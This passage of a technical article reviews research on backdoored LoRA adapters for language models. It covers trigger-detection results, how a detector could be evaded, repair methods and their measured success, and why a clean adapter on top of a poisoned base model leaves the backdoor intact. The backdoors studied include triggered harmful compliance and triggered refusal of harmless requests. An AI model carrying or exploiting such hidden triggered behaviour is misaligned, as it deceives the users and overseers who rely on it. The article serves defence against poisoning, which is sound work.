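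Obidov and Guo tested a program that monitors selected matrices and rejects suspicious prompts, using 75 backdoored adapters on five models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. It rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and 3.4% of those without one. The choice of matrices made a large difference. Monitoring all of them caught 81.2% of triggers, and monitoring a random 5% caught 54.9%.

A false-alarm rate of 3.4% is high for a filter that runs on every request. Obidov and Guo assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and set the threshold to reject about 0.1% of ordinary prompts, so the actual rate was about 34 times the target. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, the filter would reject about 340 harmless prompts for each triggered one. All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the experiment didn't measure how often the filter would reject prompts to a clean adapter. A rejected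 prompt is therefore not good evidence that an adapter has a backdoor.

LoRAScan needs the adapter as a separate file, because a merged layer no longer calculates Ax. Obidov and Guo argue that merging weakens the signs of a backdoor, but their comparison with three detectors for merged models, which did worse, is weak evidence for this. The best of the three rejected 72.1% of triggered prompts, but it reads only the text of the prompt, so merging can't have affected it. The other two measure different things from LoRAScan. Better evidence is that detection fell from 98.5% to 92.3% when the signal was measured after the second factor, B, instead of after A. A direct test would apply the same measurement before and after a merge. Even without that test, there is good reason to leave a suspect adapter unmerged, because merging makes it harder to monitor and remove.

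Obidov and Guo did not test the program against attackers who know about it, though they mention that someone could train an adapter to avoid sharp peaks. Another weakness is that the selection of matrices depends on how the adapter file divides each weight change between A and B, so the program could monitor different matrices for two adapters that behave identically. Converting every adapter to a standard form first would prevent this.

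### Repairing the adapter

An experiment by Sun and colleagues is evidence against Red Hat's claim that further training can't remove a backdoor unless the trainer knows which behaviour to remove. They tried three repairs on a Llama-2-7B adapter that classifies film reviews and has a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence. Each repair used 2,500 clean reviews per class.

Plain fine-tuning continues training on the clean examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Fine-mixing restores some of the weights the adapter changed to their base-model values, then trains on clean examples.

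| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.88% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

Fine-mixing did better than the 7.2% suggests. A model with no backdoor also calls some negative reviews positive, 4.6% of them according to Sun and colleagues, so fine-mixing left an excess of only 2.6 points. DPO's perfect score, by contrast, overstates its success. Its rate was below that of a clean model, and its accuracy was 65% on a task with two possible answers, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering "positive".

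This test covered one adapter, one task and one attack. Obidov and Guo tested plain fine-tuning more widely, on the five models and three hidden behaviours from their main experiment. The figures below show how often the hidden behaviour appeared, averaged over the five models.

| Hidden behaviour | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
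| Complying with harmful requests | 86.7% | 29.2% | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Adding negative phrases | 100% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 7.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

For the first behaviour, the trigger hardly mattered after the repair because the models had, on average, become almost as compliant without it. The results varied widely by model. Llama-3 complied with 2.6% of untriggered harmful requests before the repair and 51.9% after it, while DeepSeek's rate fell from 24.7% to 8.5%. Because a repair can make a model comply with harmful requests even without the trigger, anyone who attempts one should test the model's refusals again afterwards.

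The six other repairs in the comparison, which included pruning weights and storing them with fewer bits, left the backdoors working 91% of the time on average.

### Why a second adapter may not help

In these experiments, clean training weakened the backdoors. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* reports much worse results when the backdoor is in the base model and the clean training uses LoRA. Across all 18 combinations of model, trigger and task, attack success was still between 84% and 100% after clean LoRA training. Full fine-tuning did better but was unreliable, leaving attack success anywhere from 9% to 100%. On the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it left attack success at 98% or more in every case.

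The researchers argue that low rank isn't the main reason. LoRA adds its weight change to the poisoned weights and leaves them in place, so on a triggered input the adapter has to push towards the right label more strongly than the base model pushes towards the attacker's. In a simplified model with one linear layer, this is certain to happen if the factor s that scales the adapter exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ)

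Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base matrix and of BA. ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger favours the attacker's label. ρ_eff measures how strongly the adapter favours the right label, minus how much the trigger can disturb it. If σ_pre is 40 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_eff is 0.25, then s* is 2 × 40 = 80. With Hugging Face's default settings, the scaling factor is 1.

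Experiments fit the general pattern. As a finished adapter for a Llama model was scaled up, the backdoor kept working up to a certain point and then mostly stopped, but at a factor of 128 the model also became less accurate on ordinary text. The researchers' own method, RoRA, trains the adapter to rely less on the base weights and to avoid their main directions, then scales it up. In one Llama test, it reduced attack success from 100% to 2%, with clean accuracy about two points lower. On the grammar task, with a sentence as the trigger, attack success was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa, two older models.

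This suggests that merging a backdoored adapter into a model and training a clean adapter on top will probably not remove the backdoor. Continuing to train the suspect adapter's own factors changes the weights that contain the backdoor, which may be why clean training worked so much better for Sun and colleagues. The two experiments also used different models, triggers and training data, which may have contributed to the difference in results.

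### Repair, retraining or rejection

The researchers could measure the success of every repair above only because they knew the trigger, which a user with a suspect adapter usually doesn't. After fine-mixing, that user would see clean accuracy fall by less than a point but could not tell whether attack success had dropped to 7% or stayed at 100%. Repeating the weight scan would not settle the question, because nobody has shown that detectors remain accurate on adapters after an attempted repair.

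Rejecting the adapter avoids this problem. Unloading a separate adapter restores the base model exactly, leaving no trace of the backdoor. If someone has merged the adapter, the user can go back to a clean copy of the base model. A fully fine-tuned model has no comparable remedy, because discarding the suspect change means discarding the whole model.

Retraining often takes no more data than repair. Sun and colleagues used 5,000 clean, labelled reviews for each repair, while Lelle trained a clean adapter for a different task on only 546 examples. A user who has enough clean examples to attempt a repair can probably use them to train a new adapter on the original base model. They will then know what data went into the adapter, though they still have to check that data for poisoned examples.

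Repair makes more sense when the user can't reproduce the adapter's skill, perhaps because the publisher trained it on private data or through expensive reinforcement learning. Fine-mixing is the best-supported method for that case, but the evidence comes from one experiment. The user should then treat the repaired adapter as new and untrusted, repeat the checks and keep the restrictions on what the model can do. If a service must keep using a suspect adapter while its owner trains a replacement, a filter such as LoRAScan could reduce the risk, provided users can tolerate having a few ordinary requests in every hundred rejected.
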